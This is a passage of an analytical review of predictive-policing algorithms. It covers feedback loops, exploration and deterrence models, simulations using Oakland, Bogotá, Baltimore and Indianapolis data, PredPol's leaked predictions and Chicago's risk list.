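It is unclear how much of that accuracy was real, because scoring forecasts against recorded crimes is circular validation. If people in minority neighbourhoods suffer more crime, the penalty takes patrols away from them, as Mohler and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty is based on the assumption that patrols per head should be equal, whereas inverse weighting at least uses evidence about where the police looked.

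### Sending patrols where the forecast is low

No formula can correct for places that nobody visits, so a force has to send some patrols regardless of the prediction. Computer scientists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means acting on existing data. It is hard to decide how much to explore, because exploratory patrols take officers away from places that may need them more.

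*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) models a police force that divides its officers among districts each day. Each officer catches one offender if there is one left to catch. If the force sends five officers to a district with three crimes, it learns that there were three, but if there were nine, it learns only that there were at least five. The goal is to catch as many offenders as possible while giving someone who commits a crime nearly the same chance of being caught in every district.

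Elzayn and colleagues proved that if crime can follow any pattern, any method with a guarantee must explore on an impractical scale: it must, for many days, send each district at least half as many officers as it has residents. Suppose a district of 100 people is usually quiet but has a rare bad day, with 49 crimes in one version of the district and 100 in another. A force that never sends at least 50 officers there can't tell the two versions apart, however long it waits, so it can't know an offender's chance of being caught.

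The second answer assumes that daily crimes follow a Poisson distribution. The force can then estimate the average from quiet days, and the average determines how often bad days occur. Under this assumption, a simple method works: the force starts with an even split of officers, re-estimates each district's average every day and uses the best fair allocation for those estimates. If the new plan would leave a district with no officers, the force repeats the previous day's plan.

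Daily counts of reported crime in Philadelphia from 2006 to 2016 fitted the Poisson assumption well, and the method learned quickly on them. But the test treated these counts as the true number of crimes, so it supports the method less than it seems to. In the model, officers also find every available offender. Real patrols fall somewhere between that and stopping people at random. With random stops, assigning officers in proportion to population is enough to give offenders in every area an equal chance of being caught, so the force needs no crime data.

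Elzayn and colleagues also hold each district's average fixed, so a force that has learned it can rely on it indefinitely. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, let the danger come and go. A neighbourhood switches unseen between a safe state, with no crime, and a risky one, with crimes at rate $\lambda$. The police find crimes only by patrolling. Let $p$ be the probability they give to the risky state and $y$ the level of patrol, from 0 to 1. Discovering a crime sends $p$ to 1. Until then it moves according to

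$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \rho_L(1-p) - \rho_H\,p - \lambda y\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho_L$ is the rate at which a safe neighbourhood turns risky and $\rho_H$ the rate at which a risky one turns safe. The last term is the reassurance that police get from patrolling and finding nothing. Without patrols it vanishes, and $p$ drifts back to its long-run average.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose both switching rates are one a year, so the long-run average of $p$ is 0.5. The risky state brings four crimes a year, each costing 1 if the police miss it, and full-time patrols cost 1.6 a year. Without patrols, missed crimes would cost an average of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ a year, so a force that ignores its data patrols all the time, at a cost of 1.6 a year.

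A force that uses its data but thinks only about today patrols when $4p$ is above 1.6, that is, when $p$ is above 0.4. After a quiet spell, $p$ falls to 0.4 and stays there, because more patrolling would push it lower and the patrols would stop, but without patrols it rises again and they resume. The force ends up patrolling about 21% of the time. Patrols then cost 0.33 a year and missed crimes cost 1.27, for a total of 1.6, the same as patrolling all the time.

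The saving would come from periods when the police are confident enough of safety that staying away is clearly profitable. They never become that confident, because they could only do so by patrolling. The best policy is to keep patrolling somewhat below the 0.4 threshold, accepting a small loss each day in exchange for the information patrols provide.

Unlike the force in the urn model, this one never mistakes a lack of records for a lack of crime, so inverse weighting would not help it. *Predictive Enforcement* (2024), an earlier version of the theory, applies this to a city that also has a neighbourhood where crime is known to be high. Officers who leave the uncertain neighbourhood too soon go to the high-crime one, which the force then over-polices even though its algorithm is unbiased.

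The result changes if some information comes from sources other than patrols. When residents report some crimes themselves, a lack of reports is informative even without patrols, so $p$ can fall below the threshold and the data become useful. This may explain how short-sighted prediction can still succeed in practice. New York's building inspectors had found conditions bad enough for an evacuation order in 13% of the complaints they followed up. That figure rose to over 70% once analysts ranked buildings using data from across the city government, much of which did not come from inspections.

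Two recent proposals aim to reduce the losses from exploration. Insurers usually investigate only their most suspicious claims, which can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk. In its simulations, a model trained on claims chosen this way learned the right pattern. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) instead limits how far below its usual cutoff an agency can select cases. This makes sense where a wrong choice causes large losses, but it also restricts what the agency can learn about the cases it rates lowest.

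### If patrols deter crime

Developers can fairly object that the urn model leaves out deterrence, which Mohler et al. (2015) give as the purpose of predictive patrols. If patrols deter crime, an officer who keeps returning to A should find less and less of it there.

There is evidence that police presence reduces crime. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) cites a study of Dallas patrol cars in which a 10% fall in police presence led to a 7% rise in crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) found that extra patrols in Pittsburgh reduced serious violence.

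Deterrence is simple to add to the urn. Suppose an officer who was always in an area would cut its crime by a fraction $\delta$, and one who was there for a share $x$ of the time would cut it by $\delta x$. With discovered incidents only, the average push on the split is now proportional to

$$x(1-x)\,\big[\lambda_A(1-\delta x) - \lambda_B(1-\delta(1-x))\big]$$

The loop sends all patrols to A only if the bracket stays positive up to $x = 1$. It does unless $\lambda_A(1-\delta)$ is smaller than $\lambda_B$, meaning that A would have less crime with full-time patrols than B would with none. With the Oakland rates, $\delta$ would have to be above 24% for that to happen. With rates of 10% and 11%, it would only have to be above 9%. If A and B have equal crime rates, any deterrence brings the split back to 50%.

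The objection therefore mostly holds against the most dramatic version of the loop, but it is weaker against the milder version. If full-time patrols would halve crime, the busier Oakland area still gets 70% of the patrols instead of 56.7%, and even if they would prevent 80% of crime, it gets 60%.

The Pittsburgh result also comes from the wrong kind of crime for this purpose. It is about serious violence, which victims and witnesses often report, so the loop was weak there to begin with. The loop is strongest for offences such as drug dealing, and the Oakland rates in this calculation are rates of drug crime. Patrols may deter dealers too, or dealers may move round the corner, but a fall in violence doesn't show which.

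Deterrence also makes the records understate the danger of well-patrolled places. If patrols keep a street safe, the software may classify the street as not needing them. Inverse weighting can't fix this, since it recovers the crime that remains under current patrols, not the crime that would occur without them. In the example where full-time patrols halve crime, the corrected urn settles at 55% for A, which is slightly too low.

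Patrols can set off cycles in crime if they leave an area when crime falls and return when it rises. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulates police who move, after a delay, towards areas with more reported burglaries. When the delay is short, the police damp the swings in crime. Intermediate delays produce strong, lasting oscillations, and very long delays weaken the link between patrols and crime until the pattern is hard to predict. A force that updates its crime map nightly but reassigns officers every few months might want to check which of these ranges its delay falls in.

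In a second part of their model, Che and colleagues assume that offenders anticipate patrols and commit crimes only when they expect few police. A force that considers only the immediate benefit of patrols can't deter crime fully, because it would have no reason to keep patrolling if crime stopped. Crime therefore settles at the level where the benefit of patrolling just equals its cost. If the force also patrols to learn, it patrols more often, and in equilibrium there is less crime. This advantage disappears if offenders can follow the force's estimates. Ignoring the data, using it only for immediate benefit, and patrolling to learn then perform equally well. That gives police a reason to keep their maps from the public, even though outsiders need them to check for feedback.

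## Simulations of predictive policing with city data

The urn model has two areas and one officer. A more detailed simulation can use a real city's map and records, and a formula published by a software company, to model a year of patrols. It still needs an estimate of the true amount of crime in each place. A study of Oakland took this estimate from a survey of drug use, a study of Bogotá from a survey of crime victims, and a study of Baltimore from the police's own records. These choices explain much of the disagreement between their results.

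### Oakland: drug arrests and drug use

Few people call the police about drug offences, but a national health survey asks Americans whether they use drugs. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used the 2011 survey to check the Oakland police's drug records. They started with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. They then used the survey to estimate how many of these residents used drugs and counted the users in each square of a grid.

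Police made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and poor, as elsewhere. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and mainly followed population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police records and recorded the squares it flagged on each day of 2011. Most of these squares already had too many arrests for their estimated drug use. A force following these maps would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across the three groups.

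Location is the weakest part of the comparison. The survey estimates show where drug users live, while police records show where officers found an offence. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) states its assumption that drug users commit their drug crimes at home. Lum defended this assumption in the HRDAG FAQs by arguing that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. That leaves about a third that could involve selling, which the survey estimates don't cover and which may well cluster on a few streets.

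This problem is unlikely to explain the whole gap in arrests. Even if the two clusters had ten times as many offences per resident drug user as elsewhere, police would still have made 20 times as many arrests per offence there. The twofold racial difference in targeting is less certain, because street dealing near Black residents' homes could explain much of it.

Lum and Isaac first assumed that extra patrols would discover no additional crimes. To test for a feedback loop, they then added 20% to the recorded crimes in every flagged square and fed the result back into the formula each day. The forecast for flagged squares rose steadily relative to the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, and its meaning is not entirely clear. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, describes the same step as a 20% chance each day that officers discover additional crimes in a flagged square. In a square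 with 12 recorded drug crimes a year that the software flags every day, a 20% increase would distort the data modestly by adding two or three crimes a year, but a 20% daily chance would add at least 73, far more than the 12 originally recorded.

PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crime. In the FAQs, Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drug crime because it was the offence that had an independent survey. She added that any reasonable model trained on the same records would have made similar predictions, and that the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, had just launched a forecasting contest that included drug crime.

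Isaac later disputed the company's claim. He cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told San Francisco police that the software predicted drug crime, along with burglary, car theft, robbery and several other crimes. The research group Upturn also lists drug crime among the crimes the software predicts. But its list has almost the same items as the lobbyist's, in the same order, so it may come from the same sales material and add little independent support.

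The emails show what the company was willing to sell, but not that any force used the software for drug crime. According to The Appeal's *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the Oakland study "hypothetical" for this reason, and because Oakland did not use PredPol. The description is fair because, as The Markup notes, the study contains none of the predictions that PredPol sent to police. It shows what the formula does with records that depend heavily on where officers look. The results provide little evidence about burglary, where most records start with a victim's report.

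### Bogotá: reports from victims only

Akpinar and colleagues simulated the kind of system PredPol said it was selling. Their software learned only from victims' reports, and the simulation had no arrests or patrols that could create a feedback loop, so any error had to come from differences in reporting.

The simulation is set in Bogotá because the city's chamber of commerce publishes survey results by district. Its survey for the first half of 2014 covered about 10,000 people. Depending on the district, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of crime, and between 13% and 33% of victims had reported it.

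The researchers simulated six years of crimes with a type of formula used to model earthquakes, then deleted some at random until each district had as many as the survey implied. They treated the remaining crimes as the true crimes. To make a second dataset of reported crimes, they kept each true crime with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate. They trained one model on each dataset, using about four years of data, and used each model to predict the 50 most dangerous cells in the city on each of the next 189 days. Each cell was a square kilometre, so the 50 covered 5.7% of the city. They repeated the whole process 50 times with newly simulated crimes.

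The model trained on all crimes put about the right number of hot spots in every district, but the model trained on reports made large errors in two of the biggest districts, as the table shows. The numbers of victims and reports are the survey's rates multiplied by population.

| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 502,000 | 1,088,000 |
| Residents who were victims in six months | 18% | 13% |
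| Victims who reported the crime | 13% | 28% |
| Implied number of victims | 90,000 | 141,000 |
| Implied number of reports | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| Predicted hot spots as a share of true hot spots | 20.4% | 126.1% |

Kennedy has about 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many reports. The software therefore missed four fifths of Usaquén's hot spots and gave Kennedy about three too many.

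The researchers also measured how much true crime a cell needed before the software would flag it. With complete data, the threshold was about 0.5 crimes a day in every district that regularly had hot spots. (The figure is low because the simulation scaled the population down by a factor of 40.) With only reported crimes, the threshold was 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe and 0.27 in Kennedy, so a cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get a patrol.

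This gap is larger than the reporting rates alone would produce. Victims in Kennedy report 28% of crimes and those in Rafael Uribe Uribe report 15%, a ratio of 1.9. The measure probably exaggerates the gap because it uses the least dangerous cell that the software flagged in each district. Kennedy had many flagged cells, so it was more likely to include one flagged by chance.

The errors did not follow wealth. Usaquén, one of the richest districts, has the lowest reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that burglary and theft make up a larger share of crime there, which victims may consider less serious. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also has a below-average reporting rate, at 17%. The districts that got too many patrols were mostly middle-class or working-class. A city that assumed underreporting was mainly a problem in poor districts would have missed the largest error.

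### Why dividing by the reporting rate does not fix the map

An obvious correction, if a district's reporting rate is known, is to divide its forecasts by that rate. Akpinar and colleagues tried this with the exact rates they had used to create the data. Most districts then got close to the right number of hot spots, but the software still often chose the wrong cells. In Usaquén, the level of crime at which it flagged a cell was now lower than in the model with complete data. In Engativá, the correction moved this threshold further from the correct one.

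Suppose, for example, that victims report 13% of crimes in a district with two cells, one with 60 crimes and the other with 40. On average, police receive about eight reports from the busier cell and five from the quieter one, but by chance they might receive five and seven. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 38 and 54 crimes. The total of 92 is close to the true 100, but the quieter cell still appears to have more crime, because dividing both counts by the same number can't change their order.

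With a reporting rate of 13%, the cell with less crime will have more reports about 18% of the time. At 33%, this happens about 7% of the time. Districts with low reporting therefore have too few reports, and those reports are also a poorer guide to where the crime is. A longer record would reduce the second problem if crime stayed in the same places, but not if hot spots move.

A real city would face further difficulties. The simulation gave every cell in a district the same reporting rate, but Usaquén contains both rich areas and poor ones such as El Codito. The survey asks people where they live, but they may have been robbed in another district. Bogotá would need a representative survey in each of its nearly 900 cells to correct them separately.

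The district rates may not be very accurate. If the survey interviewed equal numbers of people in all 19 districts, each reporting rate is based on only about 60 victims. Chance alone would then give the rates a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the standard deviation of the published rates is six. Much of the range from 13% to 33% could therefore be sampling error. The simulation is good evidence of how such differences would affect a map, but weaker evidence that Bogotá has them.

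Rescaling improved the district totals, so it could still help a force decide how many officers each district should get, but it is a poor basis for choosing which streets they should patrol.

### Baltimore: predictive software and ordinary hot-spot maps

A police force that gives up predictive software will probably go back to an ordinary hot-spot map made from the same records. The Oakland and Bogotá studies don't show whether that would be an improvement. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Samin Semsar and colleagues, compares the two approaches for Baltimore, where police began using predictive software around 2018.

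They tested PredPol's formula against two ordinary hot-spot maps. One used the previous month's crimes, and the other started with a year of crimes, as PredPol's formula did.

On each simulated day, the software assigned officers to neighbourhoods, and the crimes from the city's database for that date took place. Every officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so $k$ officers detected it with probability

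$$1 - 0.5^k$$

The researchers ran eight scenarios, which combined 40 or 400 officers, reports or no reports from residents, and all crimes or aggravated assaults only. In the four scenarios with reports, residents of every area reported 40% of crimes. Only detected or reported crimes went into the next day's data. Each scenario ran for 300 days from January 2019, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 runs.

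Over the whole period, PredPol's formula did best. Its patrols detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five scenarios when measured by share of officers, and in six when measured by officers relative to crime. But the trends over the 300 days were less favourable. The table shows how many of the eight scenarios each method got worse in.

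| Trend over 300 days | PredPol's formula | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Wider racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Wider racial gap in shares of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Smaller share of crimes detected | 5 | 6 | 3 |

PredPol's formula also amplified inequality between neighbourhoods faster than the maps did in most scenarios. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight scenarios. Police forces use the software they buy for years, so an average over the first 300 days overstates the advantage of a method whose lead has mostly disappeared by the end of that period.

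PredPol's formula moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. With all crimes, it over-policed mainly white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still had more officers on average in most simulations. In some scenarios, the racial gap narrowed only because officers were moving from Black neighbourhoods to white ones, and with more time white neighbourhoods could have ended up with more officers.

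These results seem to contradict the Oakland study, partly because the two studies examined different offences. The larger reason is that they define over-policing differently. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's police database as a complete list of crimes, so they counted a neighbourhood as over-policed when its share of officers exceeded its share of recorded crime. By that standard, Oakland's 200-fold gap in drug arrests would count as a 200-fold gap in drug crime, and PredPol's formula would look accurate for sending patrols to the squares with the most arrests. The Baltimore study can therefore show how far software can drift from a force's existing records, but not whether those records were fair.

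The uniform 40% reporting rate also rules out the kind of error that the Bogotá study found. The assumption that an officer somewhere in a neighbourhood will detect half of all its crimes, including burglaries, seems optimistic. This assumption and the absence of any deterrent effect probably make the feedback stronger than it would be in practice.

### Indianapolis: what equal patrols cost

The penalty for unequal patrols that Mohler and colleagues tested in Indianapolis changes how the software fits its model to past crimes. Normally it chooses the parameters that make the recorded crimes most likely, which means maximising the log-likelihood $L$. With the penalty, it maximises

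$$L - \chi \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

Here $p_m$ is the amount of patrol per person that racial group $m$ receives, calculated from who lives in the 50 squares that the model flags each day. The sum covers every pair of groups, and $\chi$ sets the weight given to inequality relative to accuracy. When $\chi$ is zero, this is the ordinary model.

The researchers made each square's baseline crime rate depend on its racial make-up as well as its past crimes, so that the penalty had something to adjust. The software can then lower the baseline in squares where one racial group lives until patrols even out. A police force that keeps race out of its data, as PredPol said its system did, could not use this method.

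The researchers fitted the models to crimes from 2012 and tested them on 2013, separately for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and motor vehicle theft. The penalty moved patrols towards downtown and the mostly white areas in the north and south of the city. It did not remove every racial gap in patrols, because they used the same $\chi$ for all four crimes. For assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still got 20% to 35% more patrols per head than white residents.

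The accuracy index in these tests is the share of crimes that fall in the flagged squares divided by those squares' share of the area. Random patrols score 1. The penalised models scored from 6 to over 15, well below the ordinary models but far above chance. Mohler and colleagues suggest the penalised models may still beat human analysts, who scored below 3 in an earlier trial. That comparison is weak because the trial took place elsewhere, and the index depends on how concentrated crime is and how much of a city the police flag.

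The criminologist Andrew Wheeler found a similarly large loss with a different method, which sets limits on inequality directly. In a hypothetical case from *New preprint* (Wheeler, 2018), full equality reduces the patrols' yield from 30 crimes to 17. He thinks a realistic aim for a police force is to show that its software does not make existing disparities worse. That would reduce the yield less, but it would allow those disparities to remain.

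In Baltimore, racial fairness and accuracy showed no such trade-off. This does not necessarily contradict the Indianapolis result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Mohler and colleagues added a penalty to one model, which moved it away from its best fit to the records and will usually reduce its accuracy on similar records. Semsar and colleagues compared different models without penalties, and one model can easily be both fairer and more accurate than another. They also judged patrols partly by the amount of crime in a neighbourhood, while the Indianapolis penalty takes only population into account. A force may therefore be able to become fairer without losing accuracy by replacing a poor method, and face a trade-off only when it tries to go further.

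### Does the bias come from the data or the model?

The Bogotá study suggests that the errors come from the data. When Akpinar and colleagues replaced the earthquake formula with a weighted moving average, which forecasts each cell's crime from its own recent counts, the errors were much the same. Rescaling the new forecasts also failed in the same way.

Chapman and colleagues simulated random crimes on a grid, and feedback loops still formed. They argued from this that the choice of model can create bias even when the data have none.

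Their control test points to a third cause, because the model created false hot spots only when its forecasts changed what went into the database. When patrols had no effect on which crimes police recorded, the earthquake formula correctly treated the random crimes as background, and no hot spots appeared. There were also none when police recorded a high share of crimes everywhere and patrols added little. A test with crime rates based on police data for Hackney (a London borough that the paper places in Kent) was inconclusive because there were too few crimes.

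Semsar and colleagues argued that the hot spots in Chapman and colleagues' simulation might reflect a shortage of police, since patrols went to only ten areas, and that the control test changed the data rather than the model. The first criticism does not fit the procedure Chapman and colleagues describe, in which the chance of recording a crime rose gradually with the forecast across the whole grid. The second is right, because showing that the model matters requires changing the model while keeping the data and the patrol effect the same.

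*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), simulated two districts with equal crime and no reports from residents. One district started with 80% of patrols. When police divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 80% and 20%. When they used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier, the district that started with more patrols had all of them after about 40 weeks.

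The classifier also sent all the patrols to one district when patrols started out equal. Each district ended up with all the patrols in five of the ten runs, after anywhere from about 75 weeks to more than 400. Any method will behave like this if it turns a 60% share of the records into more than 60% of the patrols, because the next set of records will then be more lopsided than the last.

FRA also tested the earthquake formula in an invented city of 25 neighbourhoods, where most patrols went to the five with the highest forecasts. True crime was the same everywhere, but the historical records showed 50% more crime in those five. After a year, forecasts had risen for those five and fallen for the rest. A feedback loop formed even when the historical records were accurate, so cleaning up old data would not have prevented it. Limiting extreme forecasts, a technique called regularisation, had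 some success in countering the loop.

As in the urn model, residents' reports weakened the feedback loops if neighbourhoods reported crime at equal rates. If one neighbourhood's reporting rate was more than double the other's and their true crime levels were similar, most patrols could go to the neighbourhood with less crime. FRA cautions that its simulations were fully automatic, whereas real commanders can ignore a forecast that makes no sense.

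So both sides of the dispute are partly right. Unequal reporting distorts the records before any model sees them, which is why changing the formula did not help in Bogotá. How quickly a loop grows depends on the model and on how police turn forecasts into patrols. That is why PredPol's formula and the one-year map behaved differently in Baltimore with the same crimes. Whether there is a loop at all depends on how much patrols add to the records, and here the simulations made very different assumptions:

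| Simulation | Source of true crime | Reporting by residents | Effect of patrols on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Drug-use survey | Not modelled separately | None in the main test, then a 20% increase in flagged squares |
| Bogotá | Victim survey | 13% to 33%, by district | None |
| Baltimore | Police records | None, or 40% everywhere | Each officer detects half the crimes in a neighbourhood |
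| Chapman and colleagues' random grid | Invented, equal on average | Usually a 30% baseline for all recording | Recording rises with the forecast |
| FRA's invented city | Invented, equal or unequal | Varied between tests | A visit makes detection five times as likely |

In the Baltimore scenarios with reports, police learn of 40% of crimes in a neighbourhood with no officers and 70% in one with a single officer. The officer's presence therefore increases recorded crime by 75%, compared with 20% for patrols in the Oakland article. None of these studies measured the effect. A police force could estimate it for each type of crime by comparing what it records in the same places with and without patrols, as long as it didn't choose the patrol days based on recent crime.

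## What deployed crime-prediction systems produced

PredPol never published its predictions, so the Oakland and Baltimore researchers had to recreate them from the company's formula. The actual predictions were exposed by accident, when a page on the Los Angeles police website linked to an online storage folder with no password. Gizmodo found the software's daily reports for dozens of agencies there. The Markup and Gizmodo downloaded 7.8 million predictions and kept the 5.9 million for 38 American police forces and sheriff's offices with at least six months of data between 2018 and 2021.

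### Where PredPol sent officers

Each prediction was a box, 500 feet on each side, for officers to patrol during one shift. The reporters matched every box to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, because the census had no recent figures on race and income for anything smaller. In each jurisdiction they took the 5% of block groups with the most predictions and the 5% with the fewest, and compared the residents with those of the whole jurisdiction. The table shows the number of jurisdictions where a demographic group made up a larger share of residents in those block groups than in the whole jurisdiction.

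| Residents | Higher share in the most-targeted areas | Higher share in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Income followed a similar pattern. Households earning under $45,000 were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions, compared with 8 jurisdictions for households earning over $200,000.

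The link between predictions and race was weak in most places. The reporters calculated a rank correlation between a block group's predictions and its racial make-up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The median across jurisdictions was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. The disparity was much larger in some places, such as Salisbury, Maryland, where the median block group was about 26% Black and the most-targeted ones were at least 51% Black.

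Block groups are much larger than the boxes, which seems to have hidden some of the disparity. The reporters looked inside 135 block groups whose population had changed little since 2010, the last year with block-by-block figures. In 89 of them, the predictions fell mainly on blocks with a higher share of Black and Latino residents than the block group as a whole. In one mostly white part of Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction was for a block where almost everyone was Latino.

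An area's residents may also differ from the people patrols would meet there. In Farmers Branch, Texas, one of ten jurisdictions that did not fit the pattern, many boxes covered car parks at shops and sports fields. The analysis counted these boxes as targeting the white neighbourhoods around them.

The leak also shows that Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 PredPol predictions of drug-related offences. Before the leak, critics of the Oakland study could say that nobody had shown a police force using PredPol for drug crime. Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, replied that it advises agencies to leave out offences where officers have discretion, but that agencies decide for themselves. Piscataway's police chief called the software "a useless tool", so its officers may not have acted on many of the predictions.

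MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said they included test reports the company generated after agencies stopped using the software, and duplicates from Jacksonville, Texas, which had set up too many shifts. The reporters had already removed predictions that fell outside the dates of use they confirmed for each agency. They kept Jacksonville's predictions because the police there had received them. One area of the town, with 1,810 residents, got 19 predictions a day, but dropping Jacksonville, one of 38 jurisdictions, would barely change the table.

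His more important reply was that if some areas got more boxes, it was because their residents "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". The company's founders had tested a penalty for unequal patrols in Indianapolis, but he said the company had not adopted it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. This argument assumes that reports track victimisation and that residents gain more from the patrols than they lose, and the leaked predictions can't show whether either assumption is true.

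### Did officers follow the predictions?

Eleven agencies gave The Markup arrest records. In all 11 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in Salisbury they had nearly seven times as many. But arrests in the predicted areas were no more common on days with a prediction than on days without one. The records showed neither the drop in arrests that PredPol claimed its patrols would bring by deterring crime nor the increase that its critics expected.

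The simplest explanation is that officers often didn't act on the predictions. West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed them on to individual officers. In Los Angeles, police logs showed officers spending less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. The feedback loop in the urn model can start only if officers patrol where past records send them, so it can't start if they don't follow the software. The arrest data are too limited to rule out a loop elsewhere, because almost no agency would disclose when its officers had visited a predicted location.

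### Plainfield's hit rate

Plainfield, New Jersey, disclosed how its police used the software. The department paid $20,500 for a year of access but hardly used it. Officers entered only 129 of the 23,760 predicted boxes during the predicted shift, and the department says even those visits were coincidences. Plainfield is therefore a good place to test the software's accuracy, because patrols can't have deterred many of the predicted crimes.

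The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* found that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions for unpatrolled boxes matched a reported crime of the predicted type, place and shift. The match rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software grouped together, and 0.1% for burglary. The reporters were generous about location, using boxes 600 feet square to allow for imprecise addresses.

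Almost any forecast would score badly on this measure, because the software made 80 predictions a day and police received only 336 reports of the relevant crimes in almost ten months. Even if every reported crime had matched one prediction, only 1.4% of the predictions would have come true.

A fairer test compares the software with boxes chosen at random. The Markup did not publish that rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Police received 139 reports of robbery or aggravated assault over 297 days. Each prediction lasted 11.25 hours, and the software used about 360 locations. If every crime fell in one of those locations, and was equally likely at any hour, the chance of one in a randomly chosen location during a given shift was about

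$$\frac{139}{297} \times \frac{11.25}{24} \times \frac{1}{360} \approx 0.0006$$

or 0.06%. The software's 32 matches in 5,722 predictions give a rate of 0.56%, about nine times as high. For burglary, the same method gives a chance rate of 0.05%, so the software did about twice as well as chance. It matched only eight burglaries, when random choice would have matched about five, so the difference could be luck.

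The ninefold advantage is probably an overestimate. Some predictions overlapped, and the 32 matches involved only 20 separate crimes. Counting each crime once cuts the advantage to about sixfold, or to just under threefold if all the crimes also happened during the hours the predictions covered. The Markup concluded that the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That fits the burglary predictions but seems too harsh for robbery and assault.

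Police don't choose where to patrol at random, though. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of reported crime occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Picking at random from those blocks would do about 11 times better than picking from all the city's blocks, without any software. Those blocks were identified in hindsight, so a list made in advance would do somewhat worse. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in her master's thesis that many officers there believed their own experience led them to similar predictions. The Markup has published the predictions, crime reports and code, so it would be easy to compare the software with a simple list of the Plainfield blocks with the most reported crime.

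Plainfield was also an exception to the racial pattern. According to The Markup's *Plainfield, N.J.* data sheet, the most-targeted areas were 61% Latino and 12% Black, while the city as a whole was 31% Latino and 34% Black. The city has 35 block groups, so the figures for the most-targeted areas describe only about two of them.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List started from research showing that homicide victims tend to have social ties to earlier victims. The first version, in 2013, used only arrest records. For each person, it counted how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims, and how many victims were one step further away in the network of joint arrests. Commanders received a list of 426 people and almost no guidance on what to do about them.

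*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this version for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Within a year, three of the 426 people on the list became homicide victims, a rate of 0.7%, or about 233 times the rate among residents with no criminal record. The list predicted victims far better than chance but gave police very little to act on, because it missed more than 99% of the city's 405 homicide victims that year and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed.

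Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with others who had similar risk scores, ages and arrest histories. Those on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police said this was because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

If that is right, the list affected the records used to judge the people on it. Later versions of the model counted arrests for violence, so an arrest that came from being on the list could raise someone's next score. The evidence for this loop is thin. Nine people on the list were arrested for shootings, compared with five in the matched group. The records gave dates for only five of the nine shootings, and one of those five happened before the list existed.

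When the evaluation came out, police said they were already using version 5. Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By July 2018, the list had grown to 399,412 people, because the model now scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years. It could score someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour but not a gunshot victim with no arrests.

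The inspector general called the scores unreliable, meaning that police had no adequate basis for using them, but did not test how well they predicted shootings. The office found that police had left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019, and that arrests counted even when they led to no charges or to an acquittal. One district commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police had confirmed 16% as members. People who received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

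The Markup cites a Chicago Sun-Times finding that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men. The inspector general noted that the demographics of everyone with a score matched those of arrests. Because every arrest produced a score, this match was inevitable and is not evidence that the arrests were unbiased.

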